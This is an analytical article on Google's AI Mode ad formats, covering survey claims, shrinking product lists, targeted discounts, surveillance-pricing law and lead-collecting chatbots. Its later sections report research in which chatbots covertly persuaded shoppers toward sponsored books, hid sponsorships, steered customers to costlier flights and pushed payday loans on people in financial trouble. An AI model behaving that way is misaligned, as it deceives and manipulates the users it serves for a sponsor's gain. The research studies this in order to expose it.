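To show that people want this kind of help, Google reported that 75% of people make faster, more confident decisions using AI Mode. The figure comes from an online survey of 13,189 adults in 25 countries, which the polling company Ipsos ran for Google in December 2025.

According to the footnote to Google's announcement, those adults had all bought something in the previous week that required some thought, and they all used AI Mode or AI Overviews for shopping. The survey therefore left out people who had never tried the AI features or had tried them and given up. The result describes shoppers who already use these features, but Google presented it as a fact about "people".

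Respondents could also qualify by using AI Overviews alone, although Google's claim is only about AI Mode. They judged their own speed and confidence. Google did not compare them with similar shoppers who used ordinary search, or check whether they were happier with what they bought.

A randomised experiment on AI Overviews provides a better test than Google's survey. Among 1,065 people using Chrome on a computer, AI Overviews reduced clicks to other websites by 39.8% but did not measurably improve how people rated their searches, according to PPC Land (2026). Google's survey would suggest an improvement. AI Mode is a different product and may do better, especially for shopping.

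Even if AI Mode does make people more confident, that is little evidence about the new ads. Google ran the survey five months before it announced the formats, and the 75% figure is about AI Mode in general. Confidence also has a drawback when some of the advice is paid for, since a confident shopper has less reason to check it.

### Fewer products on the page

An ordinary Google shopping search shows dozens of products, but AI Mode often shows none. Over 21 days in July 2026, Productrise, a company that tracks unpaid product listings on Google, counted the products that each version showed for more than 100,000 shopping queries in the US and the UK. It entered each query into both versions on the same day, without personalisation.

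Standard search showed at least one product for about 88% of the queries, and AI Mode for about 23%. When products appeared, standard search showed 22.5 on average and AI Mode showed 4.3. Multiplying each share by its average gives roughly 20 products per query in standard search and one in AI Mode, hence Productrise's headline figure of 95% fewer. For "neck cream", standard search showed a row of products to buy, while AI Mode wrote a text with links to reviews.

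The study probably exaggerates the gap that shoppers experience, because its queries were short keywords and people tend to ask AI Mode longer questions. A person who types "neck cream" may want to know whether it works, but someone who asks which fragrance-free neck cream to buy for under $30 would presumably get more products. Productrise replies that most people reach AI Mode from the normal search box with ordinary keywords. Productrise also sells a service for tracking listings, so it benefits from a dramatic result.

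A second study in August found similar averages of 27.8 products in standard search and 3.9 in AI Mode, for queries where both showed products. Search Engine Journal noted that the queries came mainly from products Productrise already monitored, and that the company did not describe them as a random sample. Only 1.28% of the products in standard search also appeared in AI Mode, partly because standard search shows so many more. About a quarter of the products in an average AI Mode answer (0.94 of 3.9) also appeared in standard search, according to PPC Land.

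Productrise's founder, Hugo Huijer, has an innocent explanation for the short lists. Google doesn't need to show twenty products at once if it expects a follow-up question about price or brand. He expects each remaining place to be worth more.

*The Funnels New Gatekeeper* (Citation Labs, 2026), a study of major purchases such as televisions and washing machines, found that 74% of participants using AI Mode chose the item it ranked first. Few noticed that they were seeing fewer brands than in standard search. Only 48 people took part, and the first item may often have been the best one. The study also did not test whether people would treat a paid entry the same way. Participants rejected unfamiliar brands on their names alone, so a sponsored placement might do little for a little-known company.

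Having fewer places for ads can raise the price of each place as well as its value. Suppose five shops sell equally good shoes and would pay at most $2.00, $1.60, $1.20, 80 cents and 40 cents for a click. With four places, the shop in the last one only has to beat a bid of 40 cents, but with one place, the winner has to beat $1.60.

However, paid places in AI Mode are less scarce than free ones. Schwartz counted four ads in one response, which matches the limit on text ads in standard search since 2016. A typical AI Mode answer that shows products has about four unpaid ones, so ads could make up half of what the shopper sees. A shoe shop that used to appear free among 22 products may now have to pay to appear at all. This gives Google a financial reason to keep the free lists short, though the data don't show that it shortened them for that reason.

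### What the label has to do

When an ad appears inside an answer, its label is almost the only thing that distinguishes it from a recommendation. In Kaziukenas's example, the paid coffee maker had a picture, price and star rating like the unpaid ones, plus a small "Sponsored" tag. Google does more to distinguish ads in standard search. Since October 2025, it has grouped text ads there under a larger label that stays visible as people scroll, with a button to hide them, according to Google's announcement of the design.

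No US federal law specifies what an ad label in an AI answer must look like. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive practices and can act against an ad that people mistake for something else. In 2013 the FTC wrote to search companies, including Google, asking them to separate ads from other results with clear labels and visual cues such as shading or borders. The letter is nonbinding guidance, but in it the FTC said the same principles would apply as search changed.

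EU law is more explicit. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires companies to disclose clearly which search results are paid advertisements and whether a seller has paid for a higher ranking. The Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to show on whose behalf an ad appears, although it treats search engines as a separate category. These rules have not yet been tested on the new formats because Google has not announced AI Mode ads in any EU country.

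A visible "Sponsored" tag probably meets the basic requirement in both places. The AI explainer is a harder case, because a shopper might think the label covers only the picture and the price, and read the explainer as Google's impartial opinion. She would then know she was looking at an ad but still be misled about part of it.

Enforcement is also difficult, because a regulator can look up an ordinary ad, but Gemini may write a different text for every question. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) notes that it is not yet clear how regulators would check compliance when output varies between users. *Position* (2026), a paper on attempts to influence AI answers, proposes extending FTC-style disclosure to the sources an answer relies on, so that readers would know if a cited review earned a commission. It also warns that too many labels can backfire, and recommends controlled experiments to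 see what people understand.

The largest recent experiment on labels in AI answers, *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), addressed a slightly different question. It used 258 conversations with AI models and inserted a short ad into each answer at one of four points, from before the first sentence to after the last, with and without a "Sponsored" label. People compared the placements in pairs and made 18,576 judgments, including which ad was easier to notice and which answer they preferred.

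People generally liked a placement less if it made the ad easier to notice. Labelling the ads also shifted their preference towards the end of the answer. This suggests shoppers would be happier with Google's blocks at the bottom than with a labelled Highlighted Answer in the middle of a list. But the researchers had asked participants to compare the ads, so the experiment can't show whether an ordinary shopper would notice the label.

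People seem to care whether they can tell when an AI answer contains an ad. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of 48 people from April 2025, before Google put ads in AI Mode. In the survey, 64.6% found ads in AI answers unacceptable, and some worried that hidden ads would influence them without their knowledge. The sample is too small to support much of a conclusion about the wider public.

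In October, Google said that people click on sponsored and unpaid products in AI Mode at similar rates, and offered this as a sign that the ads are useful. That may be right, but the rates could also be similar because people can't tell the two apart. Google could test this by asking shoppers after a session which of the products they had seen were ads. It has not published such a test for AI Mode.

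## Direct Offers: a discount assembled for one search

With Direct Offers, a retailer can give a discount to only some shoppers, whereas a price cut that triggers a Universal Cart alert goes to every buyer. The retailer tells Google which discounts it is willing to give, and Google's AI decides who sees them in AI Mode.

### From a single discount to an assembled deal

Google began the pilot in January 2026. Srinivasan's *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed* (2026) gives the example of someone who hosts a lot of dinner parties and asks AI Mode for a stylish dining-room rug that is easy to clean. AI Mode finds suitable rugs as usual, but a retailer can now add a discount, such as 20% off, to its own rug under the label "Sponsored deal". The first participants included Petco, Samsonite and Rugs USA. By May, Google had also named Chewy, Gap and L'Oréal, though it gave no sales results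 for any of them.

Google's Ginny Marvin said the AI would choose when to offer a discount based on "shopper intent and market context", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Direct Offers Ads & Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026). Retailers did not have to write rules about who should get one. Marvin also promised that the AI would never "invent" a deal, because it could use only the retailer's product feed and uploaded promotional codes.

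At Marketing Live, Google announced a more ambitious version, in which Gemini would assemble a deal for a particular search. Retailers would upload discounts, giveaways and local coupons, along with a list of eligible products and some limits, and use AI Brief to describe the shoppers they wanted. The dinner-party host might get 10% off the rug and a free non-slip pad, while someone looking for a nursery rug might get a different bundle. Google also made the offers more prominent. They had appeared only in AI Mode's product viewer, and now they could appear in the answer itself, beside other products.

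Marvin's promise is less reassuring once Gemini can combine promotions. The retailer still supplies each promotion, but perhaps nobody who works there sees the combined deal before the shopper does. A retailer that is happy to give either a discount or a free pad may not want to give both. Google's *Direct Offers*, the product page for advertisers, mentions "value limits" that keep deals running "without overspending", but does not explain whether a limit applies to each order or to the whole campaign.

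On stage, Google also showed a Direct Offer with a button marked "buy with one-time code". PPC Land reported that pressing it applied the discount and completed the purchase through Google Pay. Anyone can copy a public code such as Casely's FALL15 and post it on a coupon site, but a code that works only once can limit the discount to the shopper Google chose, and other customers need not know about it.

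The planned extension to travel would let companies such as Booking and Expedia show special hotel rates while someone plans a trip in AI Mode. Hotels have good reason to want this because an empty room earns nothing and a discounted one can still be profitable. If a $200 room costs the hotel $40 to clean and service, a 10% discount reduces its profit from $160 to $140, so the discount pays for itself if it raises the chance of a booking by about a seventh. Most retailers have thinner margins and can sell leftover stock later.

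In May, the pilot was still limited to US advertisers (Adegbola, 2026, *Google expands Direct Offers with AI-generated bundles, native checkout and travel deals*). In October, Google was testing a new way to add the offers to a campaign (Adegbola, 2026, *Google Ads tests new Direct Offer asset for AI Mode promotions*).

That month Google also began to collect some promotions itself. From 12 October, it would take coupons from advertisers' websites and apply them to Search and Performance Max campaigns that show a business's location, unless the advertiser opted out, according to *Google Ads will auto-apply website coupons to some campaigns from October 12* (Rijo, 2026). This is separate from Direct Offers. Google does not invent these deals either, but advertisers no longer have to submit them. A coupon that a shop put on its website for a small group of customers could therefore appear in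 an ad.

### When a discount pays for itself

Google's Dan Taylor gave the example of a grill manufacturer that offers a 10% discount and adds a free accessory if that is needed to close the sale, according to AdExchanger. He gave no prices.

Suppose the grill sells for $500 and costs the seller $350, so each sale earns $150. If 4% of 1,000 interested shoppers buy at full price, the seller makes 40 sales and earns $6,000 before paying for ads. A 10% discount cuts the profit on each sale from $150 to $100, so the seller needs 60 sales to earn the same amount. The discount is worth giving only if it raises the chance of a sale by more than half, from 4% to above 6%.

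An accessory that costs the seller $15 leaves $85 per sale and raises the share of shoppers who must buy to about 7.1%. If Gemini also added a $25 local coupon, that share would rise to 10%.

| Offer | Shopper pays | Seller earns per sale | Chance of sale needed to earn $6,000 from 1,000 shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | $150 | 4% |
| 10% off | $450 | $100 | 6% |
| 10% off and an accessory | $450 | $85 | 7.1% |
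| 10% off, an accessory and a $25 coupon | $425 | $60 | 10% |

The offer needs 60 sales to break even because 40 people would have bought the grill anyway. The seller earns $2,000 from the 20 new customers but gives away $2,000 in discounts to the other 40. If Google could show the offer only to people who would otherwise leave, every sale it produced would add $100 to the seller's profit.

Google presents Direct Offers as a way to reach those people. Marvin said the format was meant to bring in incremental sales, those that would not have happened without it. But Google also describes the target shoppers as "ready to buy", and many of them would presumably have paid full price.

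Suppose half of the 1,000 shoppers are eager, with a 7% chance of buying at full price, and half are hesitant, with a 1% chance. The average is still 4%. If the discount adds two percentage points to each shopper's chance of buying, sales to the eager group rise from 35 to 45, but profit from that group falls from $5,250 to $4,500. Sales to the hesitant group rise from 5 to 15, and profit doubles from $750 to $1,500. The seller should therefore offer the discount only to the hesitant shoppers, even though the eager group would produce three times as many discounted sales.

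Google may be able to tell the two apart. Srinivasan told PPC Land in February that AI Mode gives "a lot more context into the user journey" than ordinary search, including whether someone is still looking for ideas or wants to buy. But Google could know that a shopper is close to buying without knowing whether she needs a discount. To find out, it would have to withhold the offer from some similar shoppers at random and compare how many in each group buy.

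### Paying with a discount and paying per click

A discount costs the seller money only when someone buys, and the shopper keeps that money. Sellers pay Google for a click even if the shopper doesn't buy, so one whose ads attract people who are only browsing can spend its whole budget without selling anything.

Sellers in the pilot seem to pay for both the discount and the click. CEW UK's *Google pilots AI-powered 'Direct Offers' for retailers*, a report from a beauty industry body, says that advertisers paid per click from their existing budgets. It gives no price, and Google's announcements of the pilot and its expansion mention neither billing nor a commission on sales. It is unclear whether pressing the button with the one-time code counts as a click.

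If the grill seller pays $2 a click and all 1,000 shoppers click, the ads cost $2,000. At a 4% chance of a sale, that is $50 per grill sold, the same as the discount. The break-even point stays at 6% as long as the offer doesn't change the number or price of the clicks, but it might change both. If the discount raised the chance of a sale to 8%, each click would be worth $8 to the seller instead of $6, so the seller could bid more. Rivals could do the same with their own discounts, and the higher bids would pass some of the sellers' gain to Google.

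Return on ad spend, the usual measure of success, could hide the problem. Without the discount, 40 sales at $500 bring in $20,000 for $2,000 of ads, a return of 10. With it, 60 sales at $450 bring in $27,000 for the same ad spend, a return of 13.5. That is a 35% improvement on a dashboard, but the seller's profit is the same, because return on ad spend doesn't subtract the cost of the goods or count the discount as an expense.

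Retailers may also feel they have to offer discounts. Search Engine Journal asked how often offers would affect which products people see, as well as which ones they buy. If AI Mode tends to show discounted products more prominently, a retailer could need a discount just to appear, and so could its competitors. Shoppers would gain from the lower prices, at least until retailers raised their normal prices to pay for the discounts.

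### The argument over personalised prices

A seller earns the most from Direct Offers when Google correctly identifies who will pay full price, and critics object to this. Lindsay Owens, who runs the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group, objected to Google's shopping plans the day they appeared in January. She wrote that combining search history, AI conversations and retailers' data could create "the ultimate surveillance pricing squeeze", according to PPC Land's *Google's shopping AI sparks surveillance pricing debate* (2026). Surveillance pricing means using personal data to charge people different prices for the same item.

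Owens was writing about the Universal Commerce Protocol as a whole. Applied to Direct Offers, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Google can infer a lot about a shopper from what she types and clicks.
2. It uses some of this information to decide whether she sees an offer.
3. Two people can therefore pay different prices for the same product at the same time.
4. The person who pays more will often be the one who needs the product more urgently or has less time to compare shops.
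5. This is unfair to her, and she has no practical way to find out.

Google has largely conceded that prices can differ between shoppers. Srinivasan (2026) wrote in *What to expect in digital advertising and commerce in 2026* that Direct Offers let a business give a shopper a tailored offer "without changing what they offer everyone else". CEW UK says the choice of offer draws on signals from shoppers' conversations and clicks, while Adegbola cites their queries and browsing behaviour. Google refers less specifically to "shopper intent", which could mean only the current question or could include months of earlier searches.

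There is less evidence that people in greater need pay more. In *Your Data, Their Profit*, her testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 4 August, Owens (2026) imagined a parent who asks Gemini about a sick child and then orders a thermometer and medicine. She argued that Gemini could detect the urgency and charge more. The example is hypothetical, and in Direct Offers the retailer sets the price. But discounts could have the same effect. A parent who urgently needs a thermometer will probably buy it at full price, so a system optimised for extra sales would be unlikely to offer her 10% off.

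Owens also cited a 2025 FTC report, which found that pricing firms and consultancies use personal data to infer how much people are willing to pay. Some promised clients 2 to 5% more revenue. The report shows that companies sell such methods, but not that Google uses them.

Google's replies in January focused on price rises. It said that Direct Offers let a retailer lower a price or add something like free shipping, and "cannot be used to raise prices". It pointed to its rule against showing higher prices on Google than on the retailer's own site, and said that "upselling", which critics had also raised, just meant showing people premium products they might like. In *Big Tech's AI Shopping Tools Raise Stakes for 'Surveillance Pricing' Laws*, Swant (2026) noted that Google had not explained what data determines who gets an offer, or how shoppers would learn why they had received one.

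Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 3 February with twelve questions, including how retailers would decide when to give "special discounts" and whether Google or its partners would show individual prices. She also asked whether Google's price rule required retailers to charge the same on their own sites as on Google. She wanted answers by 17 February, but Google does not appear to have replied publicly.

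Some privacy advocates think the alarm is premature. Megan Gray, a former FTC attorney who has criticised Google's ad labels, told Swant that upselling was an old business practice and "not the same thing as surveillance pricing". She is right about upselling, since recommending a more expensive grill does not change the price of the cheaper one. But her point does not settle the question about Direct Offers, where the price can differ for the same product.

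### When a discount works like a price rise

Suppose the grill's regular price is $500 with or without Direct Offers. A targeted $50 discount then makes the people who get it better off and leaves everyone else where they were. A neighbour who paid $500 may still find it unfair, but it has not cost him anything.

Suppose the seller raises the public price to $550 and gives selected shoppers a $50 discount. They pay $500 and the others pay $550, as if the seller had kept the price at $500 and charged some people $50 extra. This would comply with Google's price rule, because the seller's own site also lists $550. It would also seem to meet the requirement in Google's *Promotions policies* that a promotion provide a discount or an extra product or service.

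A seller could end up there without being especially devious. If five shoppers would pay up to $550 for the grill and five others up to $500, a seller that must choose one price does best at $500, where it sells ten grills for a profit of $1,500. At $550 it would sell only five, for a profit of $1,000. The price-sensitive shoppers keep the price down for everyone. Once the seller can send them a private $50 discount, it can raise the public price to $550, sell to all ten and make a profit of $1,750. Five people now pay $50 more and nobody pays less, even though the seller has only offered a discount on Google.

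The result changes if the price-sensitive shoppers can afford only $420. A seller limited to one price would charge $550 and lose those shoppers. A private discount lets them buy a grill too, and nobody pays more. So a targeted discount can let more people buy or raise prices, depending on what the seller would have charged without it, which neither Google nor the shopper can observe.

Competition should limit the damage. A seller that raises its grill to $550 may lose customers to one that still charges $500, and AI Mode can show both. Direct Offers could even help by letting a rival undercut the first seller while the shopper is deciding. Owens accepted in her testimony that an AI agent could be the most powerful comparison tool so far, provided it worked in the shopper's interest.

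Private discounts make prices harder to compare, though, because a shopper cannot see what the same shop offered somebody else. Hedges (2026), in testimony for the same hearing, called surveillance pricing "intrinsically opaque" and argued that markets work well only if people can compare prices and switch.

Americans seem to dislike trading personal data for discounts. In a survey Owens cited, 72% said they would accept smaller average discounts rather than let companies use their personal data for pricing. They may behave differently when they see 20% off a rug they want. Many already give supermarkets their data in return for loyalty discounts, though they may not think of it that way.

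### What the law requires

No general federal law in the US bans personalised prices. The most relevant rule is New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025 and requires companies to tell customers when they use personal data to set prices. When Swant asked how the law would apply to AI shopping tools, the state senator who sponsored it did not answer, and the attorney general's office declined to give specifics.

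With Direct Offers, the retailer sets the discount but Google chooses who gets it, so it is unclear which of them would have to make the disclosure. The "Sponsored deal" label would not be enough, because it indicates that a seller paid for the placement but doesn't mention personal data. A shopper who gets no offer pays more and sees no label. The retailer could argue that it used no data to set her price, since she paid the normal one.

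New Jersey went further in July 2026 with a law that forbids retailers to use personal data to set individual prices for groceries and other household essentials. The law would probably not cover a grill or a rug, but some of the goods sold by the pilot's participants might come closer to counting as essentials. New York's legislature has passed a broader ban, the One Fair Price Act, which Owens described as the strongest of any state.

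Senators from both parties opposed surveillance pricing at the August hearing, according to Legis1 (2026). Owens supported a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would require an AI agent to act in the interest of the person whose money it spends and to disclose conflicts of interest. Such a duty might require an agent to tell a shopper that someone else can get a better price.

Another Senate bill, introduced in 2025 by Ruben Gallego, Kirsten Gillibrand and Cory Booker, would ban using surveillance data to charge people different prices but allow loyalty discounts. If that exception covered any discount for selected customers, a seller could get around the ban by raising its public price and discounting it for most people, leaving the rest to pay more.

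## Business Agent for Leads and the evidence on chatbots that sell

Few people choose a university or a lawyer because of a discount. Advertisers in these fields usually pay for leads, which are potential customers who have left their contact details so that a salesperson can get in touch. Business Agent for Leads, another format Google showed at Marketing Live, replaces the form in the ad with a chatbot that collects leads through conversation.

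### How the ad works

In Google's example, a student researching universities sees an ad for one and presses "Chat". She might ask about fees, entry requirements or evening classes, and Gemini answers from the university's website. It also asks for her contact details, which go to the university. AdExchanger reported that the chatbot quickly asked for these details in Google's demonstration, which used an institution called Rainier University.

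Advertisers want this because many of the leads they pay for are useless. According to Marvin, in *42 Launches Redefining Lead Generation*, sales teams complain about spam and about people who never seriously meant to buy. A conversation can filter these out. Her examples are a homeowner who needs a contractor for a historic house and a client who needs a law firm that knows employment law. The student may benefit too, since she can avoid a sales call if she learns at midnight that the university has no evening classes.

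The format appears on the ordinary search page. PPC Land reported that in May it was in open beta for English-language accounts in the US. According to Google's India team, it was also in beta in India by 9 July, and upGrad, an education company, had recently started testing it there. Google gave no results from that test. Marvin writes that a lead who has chatted first is "fundamentally different" from one who filled in a basic form, but she gives no figures either.

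Google's earlier Business Agent for retailers is meant to sell products rather than collect leads. Google compared it to "a virtual sales associate", quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Merchant Center Business Agent* (2026). Retailers can choose its tone, and by default it copies the tone of their website, according to Google's *Get started with Business Agent*.

Google promises advertisers, on its *Business Agent for Leads* product page, answers "without the risk of hallucination or off-script answers". That is too strong, because a model restricted to a website is less likely to invent things but can still misread a page, and the page may be out of date. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Air Canada, which had to honour a refund policy that its customer service chatbot had made up. A university could face a similar dispute if its agent gave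 a wrong answer about a scholarship.

### Advice or a sales pitch

AdExchanger worried that people might take the chatbot for a purely informational service without realising that it collects leads. Google's Dan Taylor described the same exchange as "turning a helpful interaction into a valuable lead for the advertiser". A chat can answer the student's questions well and still be a sales tool, and the problem arises if she doesn't know it is one.

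She has some reason to be confused. AdExchanger expected car brands and universities to place these ads on general research queries, so she may not have been looking for this university. The chatbot also resembles the AI assistants she uses for other questions. Google's search ads carry a "Sponsored" label, but the chatbot may not ask for her phone number until several messages after she saw it.

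The website also limits the chatbot's answers. A university's site describes its strengths at length and seldom mentions that a rival is cheaper. The chatbot could therefore give her a one-sided picture even if every sentence were accurate. An admissions officer would do the same, but she would know that the officer worked for the university.

How much this matters depends partly on how well chatbots sell and whether people notice the selling. Researchers tested both in 2026, but not with Google's ad formats.

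### A bookshop with a hidden sponsor

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) built an online bookshop with 5,495 real Kindle titles at an average price of $7.40. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers living in the US to choose an e-book, which participants expected to receive afterwards.

The software randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw and treated them as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the rest, and a person who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

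The researchers ran two experiments and registered their plans and predictions beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result later. In January, 1,209 people used one of three versions of the shop:

- **Search:** a page of results with the sponsored books at the top and no labels.
- **Chat with placement:** a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
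- **Chat with persuasion:** the same chatbot, with instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

In February, another 803 people each used one of two new versions of the persuasive chatbot. In one, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some products and labeled those products "Sponsored". In the other, they told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
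|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books each person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Moving from a search page to a chatbot raised the figure only from 22.4% to 26.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised it by another 34 percentage points. The chatbots ran on five models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the researchers found no significant differences between them.

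Salvi and colleagues emphasise that the rate for the persuasive chatbot was nearly triple the rate for search. That comparison probably overstates the chatbot's advantage, because the search page in this experiment hardly worked as advertising. Its 22.4% was statistically indistinguishable from chance, whereas companies pay Google a lot for the top positions and presumably get something for their money. The comparison between the two chatbots avoids this problem, and the effect is still very large.

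In the transcripts, the chatbots praised the sponsored books and connected them to what the reader had said she liked. They also wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others, and were far more likely to attach warnings to unsponsored books. Outright falsehoods were rare. The warnings and flat descriptions of rival books were better predictors of a reader choosing a sponsored book than the praise was. Because the chatbots chose these tactics during each conversation, the researchers cannot be sure that the tactics caused the choices.

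### What people noticed, and what the labels changed

Only 22.3% of the people who used the persuasive chatbot said afterwards that they had noticed any promotion. Those who had noticed were usually right about which books the chatbot favoured.

The labels helped people identify the sponsored books, but 55.5% still chose one. This was 5.7 points lower than with the unlabelled version, but the difference was not statistically significant. Labels may still have an effect, because the researchers planned the sample to detect differences of about ten points and could easily have missed a smaller one. The two groups also took part a few weeks apart. But even people who had received a warning and could see the labels chose sponsored books well over twice as often as expected by chance.

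Salvi and colleagues suggest that a label tells people a product is sponsored but doesn't make them reconsider the chatbot's arguments for it. In some conversations, the model even presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. This is awkward for Google and regulators, who both rely heavily on labels.

Hiding the persuasion made it less effective because the chatbot had to tone down its pitch. The chatbot still led 40.7% of people to a sponsored book, and fewer than 15% of them noticed the persuasion.

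### Were the buyers worse off?

After choosing, each person could keep the book or take $1 instead. If the chatbot had talked people into books they did not want, more of them should have taken the dollar. But the share who kept the book did not differ significantly between versions, ranging from 30.3% to 38.7%.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction. They may be right, but their test is coarse. Suppose a chatbot steered a reader to a book worth $3 to her when she would otherwise have found one worth $6. She would keep either book rather than take the dollar, so the test would miss the $3 she lost. Roughly two-thirds of people took the dollar, so many of them may not have cared much which book they had picked.

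The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search version. Some people evidently liked their choice less after the disclosure, perhaps because the book was a poor match or because they disliked being manipulated. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect choices, but it doesn't establish how much the buyers lost.

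People who used a chatbot also enjoyed the experience more than those who used search, but they were no more confident that the book suited them.

### From books to Google's ads

The effect of Google's ads in AI Mode depends on how Google instructs Gemini. If Gemini describes paid and unpaid products alike, the nearest comparison is the chatbot with placement, which had little measurable effect, but if Google instructs it to argue for the paid product, the persuasive chatbot is closer. Google has not published the instructions behind its AI explainers.

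Unlike the bookshop, Business Agent for Leads represents a single advertiser, so it has no list of rivals to describe in flat language. It can still tailor its pitch. For example, it could emphasize small classes to a student who mentions that she is shy.

Someone choosing a free e-book also has little reason to check the advice, but a degree takes years and can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a student will probably talk to other people and visit other websites. A chatbot that can persuade someone to choose a book may have much less influence over where she enrols. The advertiser wants the ad to get her phone number, which is easier.

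Salvi and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the use of only one product type and one shopping session. They add that a real advertiser would match products to people's tastes, which could make the persuasion stronger than it was with randomly chosen books.

### When the company only drops a hint

The chatbots in the bookshop had been instructed to persuade. Wu and colleagues tested how models behave when a company merely suggests that they favour its sponsors, using 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. No shoppers took part, so the results don't show whether people would follow the models' advice.

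The scenarios are based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers are truthful, relevant and clear and give as much information as the listener needs. They also draw on US advertising law, and they cover seven conflicts between what helps the user and what helps the company.

Most of the tests took place on an imaginary flight-booking site. The model's instructions encouraged but did not require it to favour certain airlines. A customer then asked for help, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. The researchers changed the sponsors at random and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

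| What the model could do for the company | Across the models | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the expensive sponsored flight | 18 of 23 did so more than half the time | 37% |
| Bring up a sponsored flight when the customer has asked for another airline | All did so at least sometimes | 66% with poorer customers, 93% with richer ones |
| Describe the sponsored flight more favourably | From almost never (Claude 4.5 Opus) to nearly always (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 3% with poorer customers, 34% with richer ones |
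| Fail to mention the sponsorship | 65% on average | 74% with poorer customers, 65% with richer ones |
| Leave out the price | 21% on average | 0% |
| Solve a maths problem, then promote a paid study service | From 0% (GPT-5.1) to 47% or more | 31% or 39% |
| Promote a payday lender to someone in financial trouble | Over 60% for all but Claude 4.5 Opus | Over 60% |

The figures for favourable descriptions, sponsorship and price cover only conversations in which the model brought up the sponsored flight. Wu and colleagues report two different figures for some rates, such as Gemini's on the study service, so small differences between models mean little.

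In the flight tests, the researchers found no false statements about prices, times or stops. The models served the company by choosing what to mention, much as the bookshop chatbots did. On average, they recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well-off and 48.6% of poorer ones. Richer customers can better afford the expensive flight, but recommending it to them is still a mistake if the cheaper one is just as good. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the larger gaps. It recommended the expensive flight to well-off customers 74% of the time, while the paper gives two different figures for poorer customers, 27% and 0%.

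Companies can change this behaviour, though not always reliably. When Wu and colleagues told the models to consider only the customer's interests, most recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the payday lender, even though its instructions encouraged it to, so a model can decline a harmful promotion. But telling a chatbot to be fair is weak evidence that it is fair, so a company that does this needs to test the result.

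### Does the result hold up?

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten openly available models and two OpenAI models from the original set. The ten open models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53%. The OpenAI models also promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials. The main pattern therefore held on different models, although the replication did not include Gemini.

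The exact rates are less certain because they depend on the AI model used to judge which flight each reply recommended. When Maier and colleagues gave the same replies from the ten open models to three different judges, the share of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge.

They also found what looks like a simple defence. When they added a sentence asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations fell to 1% among the open models and to zero for the two OpenAI models.

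The paper's title mostly credits the table, but the sentence also told the assistant to choose the cheapest flight, which was never the sponsored one. A version that asked for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table worked nearly as well, at 2.4% for the open models. So the experiment shows that models obey a customer who knows exactly what she wants. The student choosing a university may not yet know what she wants, and a chatbot that can draw on only one university's website cannot give her a fair comparison table.

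The sponsorship results are relevant to AdExchanger's worry, since most of the models usually did not disclose that a flight was sponsored when they brought it up. A chatbot in an ad may likewise not disclose that it works for the advertiser. Google's "Sponsored" label is separate from the conversation, so it does not depend on what the chatbot discloses. The price results are more encouraging for the student, since Gemini 3 Pro did not hide the price even when the comparison was bad for the sponsor.

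### Steering by asking questions

A shopping assistant can also influence a choice before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested whether an assistant could favour a sponsor just by choosing which question to ask.

The study includes two pairs of headphones. Pair A costs $103 and is much better on one feature, perhaps sound quality. Pair B costs $114 and is more comfortable. Their batteries are equally good. The assistant asks the shopper whether she cares more about comfort or battery life. She truthfully says comfort, and the assistant recommends B.

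B is the right choice if comfort matters most to her. But she may care most about sound, which the question left out. If so, A would score 0.76 and B 0.52 on the study's scale of how well a product suits the shopper. She gives the same answer either way, so nobody reading the conversation can tell whether B was right for her.

In the main test, Li used four types of product, five shopper profiles and two products in each comparison. Each product took a turn as the sponsored one, which gave 40 cases. An AI model asked a single question. The same model then recommended a product in a separate step, in which it saw the question and the answer but not the sponsor's identity. Li compared three sets of instructions for asking the question:

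1. Ask about a useful difference between the products.
2. Remain helpful, but know that the platform benefits if the shopper picks the sponsored product.
3. Ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's.

The model recommended the sponsored product in 40% of cases under each of the first two sets of instructions and in 70% under the third. The slanted questions led to a worse choice for the shopper in 12 of the 40 cases and never to a better one.

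The mild hint had no effect, and Li found harm only after explicitly ordering the assistant to ask a slanted question. In the flight experiments, a suggestion was enough to sway most models. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the difference doesn't show that newer models resist commercial pressure.

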